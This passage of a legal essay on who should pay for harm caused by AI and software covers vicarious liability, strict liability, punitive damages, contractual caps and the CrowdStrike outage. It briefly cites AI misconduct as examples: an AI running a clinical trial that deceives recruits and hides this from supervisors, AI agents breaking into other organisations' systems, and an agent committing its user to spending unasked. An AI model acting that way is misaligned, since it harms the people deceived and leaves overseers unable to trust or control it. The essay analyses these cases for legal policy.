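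A court could decide the smell accident either way. Every pulse was within accepted limits, which suggests that nothing careless happened. But if a doctor invented a new way of giving a common drug and used it on patients for months without a trial or telling anybody, many juries would call that careless, however good the blood pressure readings were. Such a trial is meant to catch lasting harms like loss of smell, so a court might well find that loss within the scope of liability. Calder would say that doctors adjust the timing of infusions every day. If the court thought that pulsing went well beyond such adjustments, the patients would win, and Calder could not defend itself by saying that it did not know what its software was doing, just as an employer cannot defend itself by saying that it did not know what its employee was doing.

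Holding software to a human standard causes problems because software and people fail in different ways. A dosing program might halve the number of overdoses and still make an occasional error that no nurse would make. The firm would pay for each of those errors, with no reduction for the overdoses the program prevented. A surgeon with an outstanding record also pays for the one operation she botches, so this may be less harsh than it sounds. The human standard can also be too lenient, which seems to me the worse problem. A program that can check a patient's whole history in a second should perhaps do better than a tired doctor at three in the morning, but a human standard would excuse it for doing no better. Abbott would go further and hold people to the standard of a "reasonable robot" at tasks that machines do more safely.

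Some software does things that no person has ever done, such as adjusting a hundred pumps every second. A court could compare such software only with other software, which would be close to asking whether its design was defective.

### Which firm is the employer

Huberman leaves open whether the software's user or the firm that makes and distributes it should count as the employer. The case for choosing the user is that the software does the user's work, while the case for choosing the maker is that the software behaves as its designers prepared it to behave. Huberman adds that holding the maker liable would change the law less, because courts could treat it as a branch of product liability in which consumers expect software to behave as a reasonable person would. That would be close to Geistfeld's proposal to judge AI by consumers' expectations.

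*Acting with AI* applies the test that separates employees from contractors. Someone who controls how the work gets done is an employer, while someone who asks only for a result is a customer. In the paper's example, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had set the goal but not the method. The paper therefore argues that responsibility may fall on the developer or deployer if it let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. A user who knowingly gave the agent general authority to pay would share the blame.

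On this test the employer is Calder, not the hospital. The hospital chooses the patients and its nurses can override a rate, but it doesn't control how the software calculates one. Calder runs the program, can change it overnight and collects the fee. Diamantis's test also points to Calder, since the hospital benefits from the software but controls little of it. The answer might change if the hospital ran its own copy and trained it on its own patients' data. Courts face a similar question when an agency lends a nurse to a hospital, and they usually treat control over her work as important.

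The firm that supplied the underlying AI model is further removed from the accident, like the college that trained a nurse. Colleges are not generally liable for their graduates' mistakes, but they also have no control over graduates after they leave. A developer that still runs its model, and can change how it behaves in every hospital at once, has some of an employer's control.

Treating Calder as the employer would not always protect the hospital. Huberman notes that firms are sometimes liable even for independent contractors, where the work is especially dangerous or the law does not let the firm delegate its duty of care. If a court held that a hospital cannot delegate the duty to give safe doses, the patient could claim from the hospital too, which would matter a great deal to her if Calder were bankrupt.

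### Software that goes off on its own

Employers can avoid liability for a frolic, so firms would probably argue that bizarre behavior by their software fell outside its job. The law professor David Vladeck has warned that the agency relationship may break down when a machine chooses a course of action that its original programming did not determine. Huberman disagrees, because Lane and the abuser in *Bazley* were not following instructions either. He would hold firms liable for harm that is characteristic of the task they gave the software, including harm from a self-driving car's driving errors. But if the car ran its engine in a garage as an experiment in energy efficiency and killed somebody with carbon monoxide, he thinks the death might fall outside the task.

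That example seems doubtful by the standard of the dry dock case, because exhaust fumes in a closed garage are a danger that comes with cars, and the manufacturer had put an engine under the control of software that experimented with it. A frolic by software is also hard to imagine, because a human employee on a frolic pursues his own purposes, and Huberman himself insists that software has none.

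The job a firm gives its software should still set some limits on the firm's liability. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Canada held that a residential school was not vicariously liable for sexual abuse by a maintenance worker, because his duties did not put him alone with pupils. By the same reasoning, a hospital program that only orders supplies has little to do with the risk of an overdose, unless someone has also given it access to the drug pumps.

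*Acting with AI* keeps the idea of a frolic but changes its effect. Software is on a frolic when its logs show no chain of steps connecting the harmful act to anything the user asked for, as when a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm. The user is then no longer responsible, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a design that allowed the drift. This makes sense because a person injured by an employee on a frolic can sue the employee, while a person injured by software would have nobody to sue if the frolic released both the user and the developer. The same reasoning would apply to the AI agents that broke into other organizations' systems in 2026, since a firm could hardly argue that its agent was acting for private purposes.

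### What courts and legislatures have decided

Courts and legislatures have begun to stop firms from treating their software as a separate party, but the main decisions so far have not classified software as an employee.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to compensate him. According to Schneier, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but those words are the tribunal's summary of the airline's argument, which it rejected. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Strictly speaking, Air Canada paid for its own negligence. The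 airline said it would comply, and the decision does not bind other courts.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and "above all an expression of Google's business activities", which is close to Brady's view that AI is part of the firm. Later that month, Schneier wrote that the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it held, since tests earlier in the year had found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was then suing Google in Ontario because a summary had falsely identified him as a sex offender.

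*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the firm that supplies the software. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than a hundred jobs and discriminate against applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case. American discrimination statutes also cover an employer's "agents", and she held that Workday could be one if, as Mobley alleged, employers had given it the job of rejecting applicants. A company that only sold them a spreadsheet would not be an agent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

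The agent in *Mobley* is Workday, not its software, so Workday would be liable for its own part in the hiring. The ruling still supports the employment model in one respect, because the judge looked at the job that employers had delegated and did not think it mattered whether software or a person sorted through the résumés.

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the system's autonomy. A firm can still argue that something else caused the harm or that another person was at fault, and the injured person must still prove that the firm itself committed a tort. Calder could also still argue that nobody there could have foreseen the second dose of morphine, a defense that would not be available to an employer whose nurse had carelessly given the dose.

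### How the model differs from product liability

Under the employment model, the injured person would have to show that the software did something on one occasion that a careful person would not have done, rather than that it had a defect. This is often easier. In Calder's case, the patient could prove the second dose from the logs and would not need an expert to describe a better program. But the model does not help when the software was not doing a person's job. If a fault in Calder's program made a pump overheat and burn a patient, there would be no careful nurse to compare the program with, and product liability would fit better.

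A product claim would usually reach only Calder, while the employment model could apply to Calder or the hospital, depending on which of them controlled the work. The employment model would also avoid the American dispute over whether software is a product or a service, because vicarious liability routinely covers services.

Both kinds of liability protect bystanders as well as customers. The European directive does not cover purely financial losses, but an employer is liable for any wrongs its employees commit at work, including defamation and, in some circumstances, careless advice that costs somebody money. The difference would matter most for chatbots, which do much of their harm through words, because American courts are reluctant to treat words and ideas as products.

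The employment model has no equivalent of the development risk defence for unforeseen harm. An employer is liable even if it could not have foreseen its employee's carelessness, but it is not liable for harm that a careful employee would also have caused. Patients who lost their sense of smell, and who would lose a product claim in most places, might therefore win under the employment model if a court thought the pulsing reckless. The patient in the coma would do better with a product claim in Europe, because a court could compensate her under the employment model only by dropping the requirement that a person or program did something wrong.

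## Liability for all harm a risky operation causes

The rules described so far do little to help the patient in the coma. Some lawyers think Calder should pay her anyway, because it ran the software for profit and the software injured her.

The best case for holding Calder liable for all the harm its software causes starts with its decision to run the software. Calder's insulin calculation will injure about ten patients a year however careful everyone is, so those injuries are a regular part of the business. Calder decides how many hospitals to supply and how much to spend looking for a fix that nobody has found yet. If the patients bear the cost of their injuries, Calder has little financial reason to look harder for a fix than other firms do. If Calder bears it, the cost goes into the subscription price, and everyone who benefits from the software shares it. Strict liability would also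 simplify the trial. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that it spares courts from deciding what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. The patient would still have to prove that the software caused her coma.

*Just Strict Liability* adds a moral reason for this liability. It argues that a firm that gives a machine a task that calls for human attention fails the people affected, even if the decision was reasonable. Its examples are self-driving cars, robot journalists and facial recognition, which have led to deaths, defamation and racially biased arrests.

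### The reservoir and the mine

The legal model for this kind of liability is a Victorian case. Two mill owners hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir, not knowing that the land lay above abandoned coal workings. The builders noticed some filled-in shafts but did not take proper care over them. When the reservoir filled, the water broke through the shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine.

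In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held mill owners liable for damage to a neighbour's property even though they had not been careless themselves. The Lords upheld Justice Blackburn's rule that a landowner who collects something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" for his own purposes must pay for the damage if it gets out, and agreed that he must pay "however careful he may have been". He could still avoid liability if the neighbour was to blame, and perhaps if the cause was an act of God. Lord Cairns confined the rule to a "non-natural use" of land, which later judges took to mean an unusual use.

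Blackburn did not intend to make owners liable for harm that came as a complete surprise. He compared the reservoir to straying cattle, a leaking privy and the fumes from a chemical works, and thought it fair to hold the owner liable because the owner "knows" that such things do harm if they get out.

Gerald Boston's *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (1999) reports that courts in New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey rejected the rule in the 1870s, but that nearly half the states had adopted some version of it by the 1930s. The American Law Institute then turned it into a general rule about dangerous activities, which didn't require anything to escape from anyone's land.

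### Which software would qualify

Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces the current American test from the Third Restatement. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not "one of common usage". Anyone who carries on such an activity is strictly liable for the physical harm that results.

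The school's teaching example is a farmer who burns the straw off 50 acres. Even with every sensible barrier, about one in ten of these fires escapes and does a lot of damage. The risk is large, obvious and impossible to remove, so the farmer easily meets the first condition. Whether the farmer meets the second depends on how many people burn straw.

Almost every part of this definition is hard to apply to software. The harm must be physical, which excludes a chatbot that defames somebody and an AI agent that steals files, though an agent that shut down a hospital's network might qualify. The risk must also be highly significant. Calder's insulin error affects one patient in 100,000, a much lower rate than one fire in ten, but with a million patients a year it is almost certain to put somebody in a coma. A judge could find that risk highly significant or not. Doctors calculating by hand do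 worse, though, so it would be odd to call the software the dangerous option.

Calder does meet the requirement that the danger remain even when everyone concerned takes reasonable care. Blood tests cannot show the change in time, so a more attentive nurse would not help. The requirement that the activity be uncommon is a bigger obstacle, since hundreds of hospitals already dose insulin by computer. An activity can count as common even if few firms carry it out. Shavell (2024), who wants to abolish this requirement, lists hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas among the dangerous activities that escape strict liability because they are common.

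The Second Restatement of 1977 used six factors instead of two conditions, and these included whether the activity suited its location and whether its danger outweighed its value to the community. Simons (2009), in *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines*, notes that the drafters of the Third Restatement no longer treated value as a direct factor. So Calder could not defend itself simply by showing how many lives its software saves, although it could make that argument in a state that keeps the older list.

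Courts rarely label an activity abnormally dangerous. Boston reviewed about 100 decisions from 35 years and found that plaintiffs seldom won. Judges usually concluded, often without evidence, that reasonable care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and left the plaintiff to prove negligence. Most courts also described the activity broadly, as "storing petrol underground" rather than "leaking underground tanks". Only the narrower description covers something that is dangerous however careful the owner is. Notes to the jury instructions published by Illinois Courts list two federal appeals decisions that refused the label, one for making PCBs and one for shipping a toxic chemical by rail.

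Blasting remains the standard example. Maine's highest court adopted the Second Restatement's rule in a blasting dispute, *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting*, which Open Casebook reprints.

A judge who described Calder's activity as "calculating drug doses" would certainly refuse the label. One who described it as "letting a program invent new ways of giving drugs to patients, without a trial" would be more likely to apply it, because few firms do that and the danger is easy to see. Among other software, the most likely to qualify are systems that few firms run and that could injure many people at once, such as an experimental agent in charge of a chemical plant. Payroll programs, maps and most phone apps have no chance of qualifying.

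### Mink, solvent and the limits of strict liability

Even when an activity qualifies for strict liability, the firm is not liable for every harm it causes. The Madsen Mink Farm in Sandy, Utah, lay 100 yards from an irrigation canal. In May 1941 the canal company used explosives to repair the canal, and the noise so frightened the mother mink that 108 of them killed 230 of their young. The farm claimed $5,750.

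In *Madsen v. East Jordan Irrigation Co.* (1942), the Utah Supreme Court accepted that people who use explosives must pay for damage from flying rock without proof of carelessness. It thought the majority rule would have made the blaster liable in the same way if the shock wave itself had killed the young mink. But the blast had frightened the mothers into killing them, which was "not within the realm of matters to be anticipated", so the farm lost. The court also did not think a blaster should pay if a blast startled one man's horse into running next door and kicking his neighbour's cow.

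The result is open to doubt. The farm alleged that all mink with young are excitable by nature and kill their young when frightened, and the court ruled on the complaint before hearing any evidence. On those facts, anyone who knew about mink would have expected what happened. The court seems to have considered what a blaster would anticipate, not what a mink farmer would.

The House of Lords set a similar limit in *Cambridge Water Company v. Eastern Counties Leather plc* (1993). A tannery had for years spilled small amounts of a degreasing solvent on its concrete floor, at least 3,200 litres by 1976. Everyone assumed that it evaporated, but it sank about 50 metres into the chalk, dissolved slowly in the groundwater and drifted towards a borehole 1.3 miles away, which a water company had bought in 1976. In 1983 a chemist testing water for the company found the solvent in his own tap water.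 The water company had to develop a new source, and the Court of Appeal awarded it about £1 million plus interest.

The House of Lords reversed the award of damages. Lord Goff thought that storing large quantities of chemicals was "an almost classic case of non-natural use", so the rule covered the tannery. But the only harm a reasonable supervisor could have foreseen before 1976 was that fumes might overcome somebody. Lord Goff held that a defendant is liable only for damage of a foreseeable type, but is liable for that damage even if it took every possible care to prevent the escape.

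The water company also argued that the solvent was still seeping out long after everyone knew about the danger. Lord Goff rejected this argument because the solvent had passed beyond the tannery's control. That reasoning would not protect Calder, because it can switch off the pulsing on its own servers as soon as patients report losing their sense of smell.

The Second Restatement has the same limit, since its strict liability covers only "the kind of harm" that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. This liability therefore applies regardless of foreseeability only in the sense that the firm need not have foreseen the particular accident, how it would happen, or any way to prevent it. Under existing law, the firm does not pay for a type of harm that nobody associated with the activity. If a court treated Calder's dosing as abnormally dangerous, Calder would pay for the coma and for the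 double dose of morphine, because overdose is what makes automatic dosing dangerous. The patients who lost their sense of smell would probably not recover under this rule, much like the water company.

A rule that made companies liable for every harm their software causes would be hard to defend. Suppose Calder's software works so well that a patient goes home a day early, and a lorry hits his taxi. The software is a cause of his injury, in the sense that he would otherwise have been in bed, but few people would think Calder should pay.

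Liability could still reach further than *Cambridge Water* in two ways. The first is to argue that self-teaching software is dangerous because nobody can predict what it will do, so unpredicted harm is the kind of harm to expect from it. The law professor Ryan Calo doubted that strict liability could stretch that far. In the Legal Newsline article *Self-driving cars, thinking machines will test limits of tort law*, he said it covers only risks commonly associated with an activity and might miss the true unknowns of machines that teach themselves. Weil wants courts to stretch it, and the 2024 draft of his main paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that they use a "capacious concept of foreseeability" to decide the scope of liability for AI harm. If the concept were broad enough, the patients who lost their sense of smell would win,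 and it would be hard to say which injuries from Calder's software would not count.

The other way borrows from the law on animals. A tiger's keeper is strictly liable because of the animal's species, but a dog's keeper is strictly liable only if he knows or has reason to know that the dog has an unusually dangerous tendency, and only for harm that tendency causes. Applied to software, this rule would give nothing to the first patients who lost their sense of smell. Once the reports showed a pattern, Calder would have to pay every patient harmed afterward, even if it was working hard on a fix.

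### Autonomous machines and frontier AI

David Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, supports strict liability because he has doubts about treating autonomous machines as agents. He sees no need for new rules where people can trace a machine's decisions back to its design and programming. He is concerned with machines such as driverless cars, which act on information they gather themselves in situations their makers may not have anticipated. He uses the example of HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of the crew it should serve and, in his view, thereby stops being anyone's agent. He would make the companies behind a driverless car strictly liable for accidents where nobody can establish fault.

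Vladeck's rule mainly solves a problem of proof. A crash is about the most foreseeable harm a car can cause, and the difficulty is finding out why it happened. The rule would help the patient in the transfer accident if nobody could explain the second dose, but it was not designed for a kind of injury that nobody had imagined.

Weil is concerned with the most advanced general-purpose AI. He objects that negligence cases, including those about driving, overlook the decision to run a risk. If he hit a pedestrian with his SUV, the court would consider whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, Weil expects that a developer that did all the standard testing would escape liability if a criminal got round the safeguards and ran an enormous scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely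 to hold.

Gabriel Weil wants developers to pay for such harm so that they consider waiting before they release a system. He told Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that a developer unsure about a system should be willing to hold it back for six months until researchers have better tools for understanding it. A government rule could not easily require this, because nobody knows which tools would be enough. If one company built a model, another adapted it and a third sold it, the judge would decide which steps were abnormally dangerous. Strict liability would apply to those steps, and negligence to the rest.

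### Charging for a catastrophe that has not happened

Strict liability does not help if the accident is so large that the developer could never pay, or that no court is left to order payment. Weil proposes that when a smaller accident reveals the danger, courts use punitive damages, which they award on top of compensation, to charge the developer for the disaster it risked.

In his example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, at $100,000 each, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing a system capable of such behaviour carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each of the 100 injured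 participants therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

This sum is the right charge only if the developer could be sure that an accident like this would bring it to court. If it thought the chance was one in ten, it would expect to pay $200 million on average for a risk valued at $2 billion, so the award would have to be $20 billion. Weil told Filan that insurance policies now tend to stop at around $10 billion, and damages that a developer could never pay will do little to deter it.

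So the scheme depends on how many small accidents, which Weil calls warning shots, come before a big one. He calculates that if there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with disasters up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are only ten, the damages probably cannot deter the worst risks. If the largest insurable loss is $10 billion, dealing with a $1 trillion catastrophe this way would take at least 100 warning shots. Weil accepts that if warning shots are rare, governments may need to approve powerful systems before release, as they do with drugs.

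Current American law is far from this. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. The award in the clinical trial example would be 200 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. Weil thinks that state courts could drop the malice requirement and that legislatures could act sooner and more clearly. He would also put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would address the objection that 100 injured people should not become multimillionaires because of a disaster that never happened.

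### Objections and replies

One objection to applying the rule to ordinary software is that such software is neither rare nor very dangerous. Shavell would drop the rarity requirement, which he argues leaves a great deal of danger from common activities poorly controlled and which the first Restatement, in his view, appears to have invented. But he would keep the danger requirement, so even his version would not cover most software. Henderson's complaint that one rule cannot fit both a treadmill and a demolition robot is a weak objection to Weil's position, because Weil singles out the most advanced systems.

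Some opponents share Weil's fear of catastrophe. They point out that dynamite had already injured people and everybody agreed it was dangerous, whereas experts still dispute how likely AI is to cause a disaster. They would rather impose demanding safety duties and make developers prove they met them, as airlines must after an accident. They also think governments competing to lead in AI are unlikely to accept strict liability unless advanced AI causes some harm first.

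The Restatement requires only a foreseeable and highly significant risk, not past disasters or general agreement. Developers would find it awkward to deny that the risk was foreseeable, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A better objection is that the law could instead make developers prove they were careful. That rule would give the patient in the transfer accident most of what strict liability offers, but it would not help the patient in the coma, because Calder could prove that it had been careful. Weil would add that no list of duties can make a system safe while nobody knows how to make one safe.

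Weil's critics also doubt that a jury can estimate the risk of a disaster that did not happen. He replies that any policy for reducing AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury that has seen how a system failed knows more than a regulator did before the system's release. Juries already set damages for pain and suffering without a formula. In his view, their estimates can be inaccurate as long as they are not consistently too high or too low.

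That last condition is hard to check. If one jury puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, the first awards $2 billion and the second $20 million, and there is no record of past catastrophes to show which estimate is closer. Jurors who have just heard how a machine tricked sick people into a drug trial may well overestimate the chance. A regulator's estimate may be just as poor, but a regulator can revise it in public before anyone is hurt.

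Developers might also respond by preventing the small accidents without reducing the larger danger, for instance by training a system never to lie to trial volunteers without making it more trustworthy in general. Weil therefore wants punitive damages to be heaviest where the measures that would have prevented the small accident would also have made the large one less likely. The jury would have to estimate that reduction as well. He also concedes that liability cannot reach some dangers, such as one company's release prompting its rivals to rush out unsafe products.

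Strict liability would slightly ease Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage firms from investigating dangers, because a firm that must pay whether or not it knew about a fault loses less by finding it. Punitive damages based on the size of the risk would revive the problem, since a developer's own research into catastrophic risks would be the best evidence against it.

### Courts and legislatures so far

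By December 2026 no American court appeared to have treated building or running AI as abnormally dangerous. The lawsuits over chatbots rely mainly on negligence and product liability, and Ramakrishnan describes the new state and federal measures as mostly responses to harms such as suicides. Weil's scheme was still a proposal when he spoke at Harvard in February 2026. By then it combined strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance that would increase with a model's dangerous abilities (Harvard, 2026).

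The European Parliament recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI in 2020. The European Commission instead proposed the fault-based AI Liability Directive and later abandoned it.

Lord Goff thought in 1993 that Parliament, not judges, should impose strict liability on high-risk operations, because a statute can name the activities covered, so people know whether the rule applies to them. Britain has done this for one kind of software. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured, whether or not anyone was careless or the car was defective. Parliament could write that rule because the kinds of harm cars cause were already well known.

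## The case for limiting liability by contract, cap or statute

The rules described so far determine whether Calder has to pay for an accident. Software companies worry at least as much about how large the payment could be, and most try to settle that with their customers in advance.

CrowdStrike, which sells security software to businesses, publishes fairly typical terms. If a product does not work as documented, CrowdStrike will try to fix it or refund the unused part of the subscription. It is not liable for lost profits, revenue or data, even if the loss was foreseeable, and it never owes more than the customer's fees for that subscription. The customer is responsible for safe use wherever a failure could kill somebody, for example in life-support systems.

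One argument for such terms goes back to the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*. A mill stood idle because a carrier was slow to deliver the mill's broken crankshaft to an engineer, who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The carrier did not have to pay for the mill's lost profits, because it had no reason to know that the miller had no spare. The miller knew this and could have kept a spare or paid extra for special care.

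Business customers of software are usually in the miller's position. Suppose an hour without Calder's program costs a small clinic $1,000 and a teaching hospital $100,000. If Calder had to cover every loss, it could charge everyone the same price, so that clinics paid for the teaching hospital's protection, or it could try to estimate each customer's potential losses, which the customer knows better than Calder does. With a cap, each customer can buy as much insurance as it needs or keep its nurses in practice at calculating doses by hand.

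This reasoning applies only when the party that suffers the loss agreed to the terms. The patient in the coma agreed to nothing, so Calder's contract with the hospital cannot reduce what Calder owes her. But if she sues the hospital and wins, the contract may prevent the hospital from recovering the money from Calder. Although people who download a health app do accept its terms, American commercial law presumes that a clause excluding damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, and the European directive makes such clauses ineffective.

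### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to Falcon, its main security product. Delta Air Lines (2024) gave its account of the failure in a court complaint. The part of Falcon that Microsoft had certified was built for 20 data fields, but the update used 21. When Falcon looked for the extra field, it tried to read memory it had no right to access. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the whole computer crashed. Restarting the computer loaded the same file and caused another crash, so staff had to repair many machines by hand. More than 8.5 million computers crashed worldwide.

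Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It estimates its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, alleging that CrowdStrike had not tested the update on even one computer, had sent it to everybody at once instead of in stages, and had installed it on Delta's computers although Delta had not turned on automatic updates.

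The outage does not look like an unforeseeable accident. Testing an update on one machine costs almost nothing, so on Delta's account CrowdStrike clearly fails the Hand formula. CrowdStrike later accepted in its own analysis that it should have released the update in stages. Its defence is partly that Delta made things worse. It wrote in its motion to dismiss that Delta had repeatedly refused help and had cancelled far more flights than its rivals (NBC Philadelphia, 2024). American and United were almost back to normal within three days. This difference supports the argument from *Hadley*, since a customer's own systems largely determine how much an outage costs it.

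Delta and CrowdStrike are mostly fighting over their contract. Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reported an August 2024 letter in which CrowdStrike's lawyer put its liability below $10 million, and he has since spoken of single-digit millions. Delta negotiated its own contract in 2022 instead of accepting the standard terms, but that contract also limits liability and excludes indirect losses. If the lawyer is right, Delta will recover less than 2% of what it says it lost.

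To get past the cap, Delta brought claims in tort as well as contract. Georgia, like most states, has an economic loss rule. The rule generally prevents tort claims for purely financial losses that arise from a contract, as TechRadar's *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge* explains. Without it, a customer could sue for negligence and recover damages it had agreed to give up. Delta replied that CrowdStrike had broken duties that exist independently of the contract, such as the duty not to trespass on somebody's computers.

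In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled partly for each side in Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025), she found Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule unpersuasive because both firms were "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have agreed in their contract not to apply the rule. But she let the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass go forward, noting that CrowdStrike's president had said publicly that the company did something "horribly wrong". Courts in many states will not enforce a liability cap against claims of gross negligence, which means a failure to take even slight care.

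CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025) reported that Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. The ruling is also only a limited victory for Delta, because Georgia judges may dismiss a claim at this stage only if they are certain it cannot succeed. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reported CrowdStrike's view that the gross negligence claim survived only because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship", which courts seldom find between two businesses. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) said that the parties were still exchanging evidence. Nearly two years after the outage, no court had decided whether the cap would hold.

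### The passengers

Delta's passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so its licence terms could not limit their claims. But under a second branch of the economic loss rule, a careless firm generally does not owe strangers for money they lost if nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. The reason is that one accident can affect so many people that no firm could estimate the total loss in advance. An outage that grounds an airline, for example, also empties hotels and leaves taxi drivers without fares. Cardozo, the judge in the *Palsgraf* case, warned in 1931 against liability for an indeterminate sum to an indeterminate number of people.

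Passengers on several airlines sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance. In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (W.D. Tex. 2025), the lead plaintiff sought the cost of new flights and Uber rides. *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem, 2026) reports that others complained of stress and physical injuries while stranded. The economic loss rule might not have barred those claims.

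CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a judge had dismissed air passengers' class action over its mass outage because the Airline Deregulation Act displaces state-law claims related to airline services. Congress passed the act in 1978 to keep states from regulating airlines. The judge added that software vendors who faced such claims would probably charge airlines more, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*. The Fifth Circuit's *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026) upheld the dismissal without giving reasons, and in June 2026 the passengers asked the full court to rehear the case.

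The outage has cost CrowdStrike about $196 million after insurance. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its annual accounts, lists $60 million in the first financial year and $118 million in the second, and another $18 million followed in the next quarter. Its settlement offers to customers were too small to be material, and its insurers are covering them. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated in 2024 that the outage had cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's share price fell by 44% but has largely recovered, and Delta was still using Falcon in 2025. Customers who find it this hard to leave cannot discipline a careless supplier very effectively, which weakens the argument for leaving everything to contract.

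### Paying twice for the same cover

Another argument for limiting liability applies to injured people as well as to airlines. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance, so wider liability makes them pay, through higher prices, for a second policy covering the same bills. He is responding to the usual case for making AI companies pay regardless of fault, which is that fault is too hard to prove in opaque software and that the companies' liability insurance will compensate victims.

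Suppose Calder's insulin error costs ten patients $1 million each every year, and their own insurance covers $700,000 of each loss. A good part of any liability premium goes to lawyers and disputes over who must pay, so suppose Calder's insurer charges $1.80 for every dollar it pays out. Making Calder pay for every coma would then add $18 million a year to the price of the software. The patients would gain $3 million in new compensation, and the other $7 million would pay bills that their own insurers already cover. Even if those insurers reclaimed the $7 million and cut their premiums to match, patients as a group would be paying $11 million for $3 million of new compensation. The rule would make them better off only if any extra safety, and the security of being fully covered, were worth the other $8 million.

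That seems unlikely in the insulin accident, where the ten injuries cost a total of $10 million and nobody knows how to prevent them. The argument is much weaker for the transfer accident. If Calder expects to win such cases because nobody can prove which test it skipped, it has little reason to run the test, and making it pay could prevent many overdoses. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might reduce risk for this reason, but argues that the reduction must be large enough to cover the cost of the duplicated insurance, which earlier writers mostly left out.

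The same fact can support the opposite conclusion. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, notes that health and disability insurers do not charge people more for using riskier AI products. Patients therefore have no financial reason to avoid a dangerous product, and their insurers do not push the maker to improve it. For physical injuries, he would make manufacturers and deployers pay the full cost, because they are the ones who can respond to it. His argument is persuasive in hospitals, where patients do not choose the dosing software and usually do not know it exists. Geistfeld's figures also look worse for people without insurance, and health insurance never pays for pain or a lost sense of smell.

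Businesses have duplicate cover too. In July 2026 Homesite, a cyber insurer, asked a federal court to rule that it owes United Airlines nothing for the CrowdStrike outage. Homesite says that third parties have already fully compensated United (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*) and that the airline is trying to recover twice (Romero (2026), in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). Having one's own policy also does not guarantee quick payment. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* (2026) describes how Southwest went to the Fifth Circuit and back before a court sided with it, in January 2026, over the cost of rebooking passengers after a system failure.

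### Losses that arrive all at once

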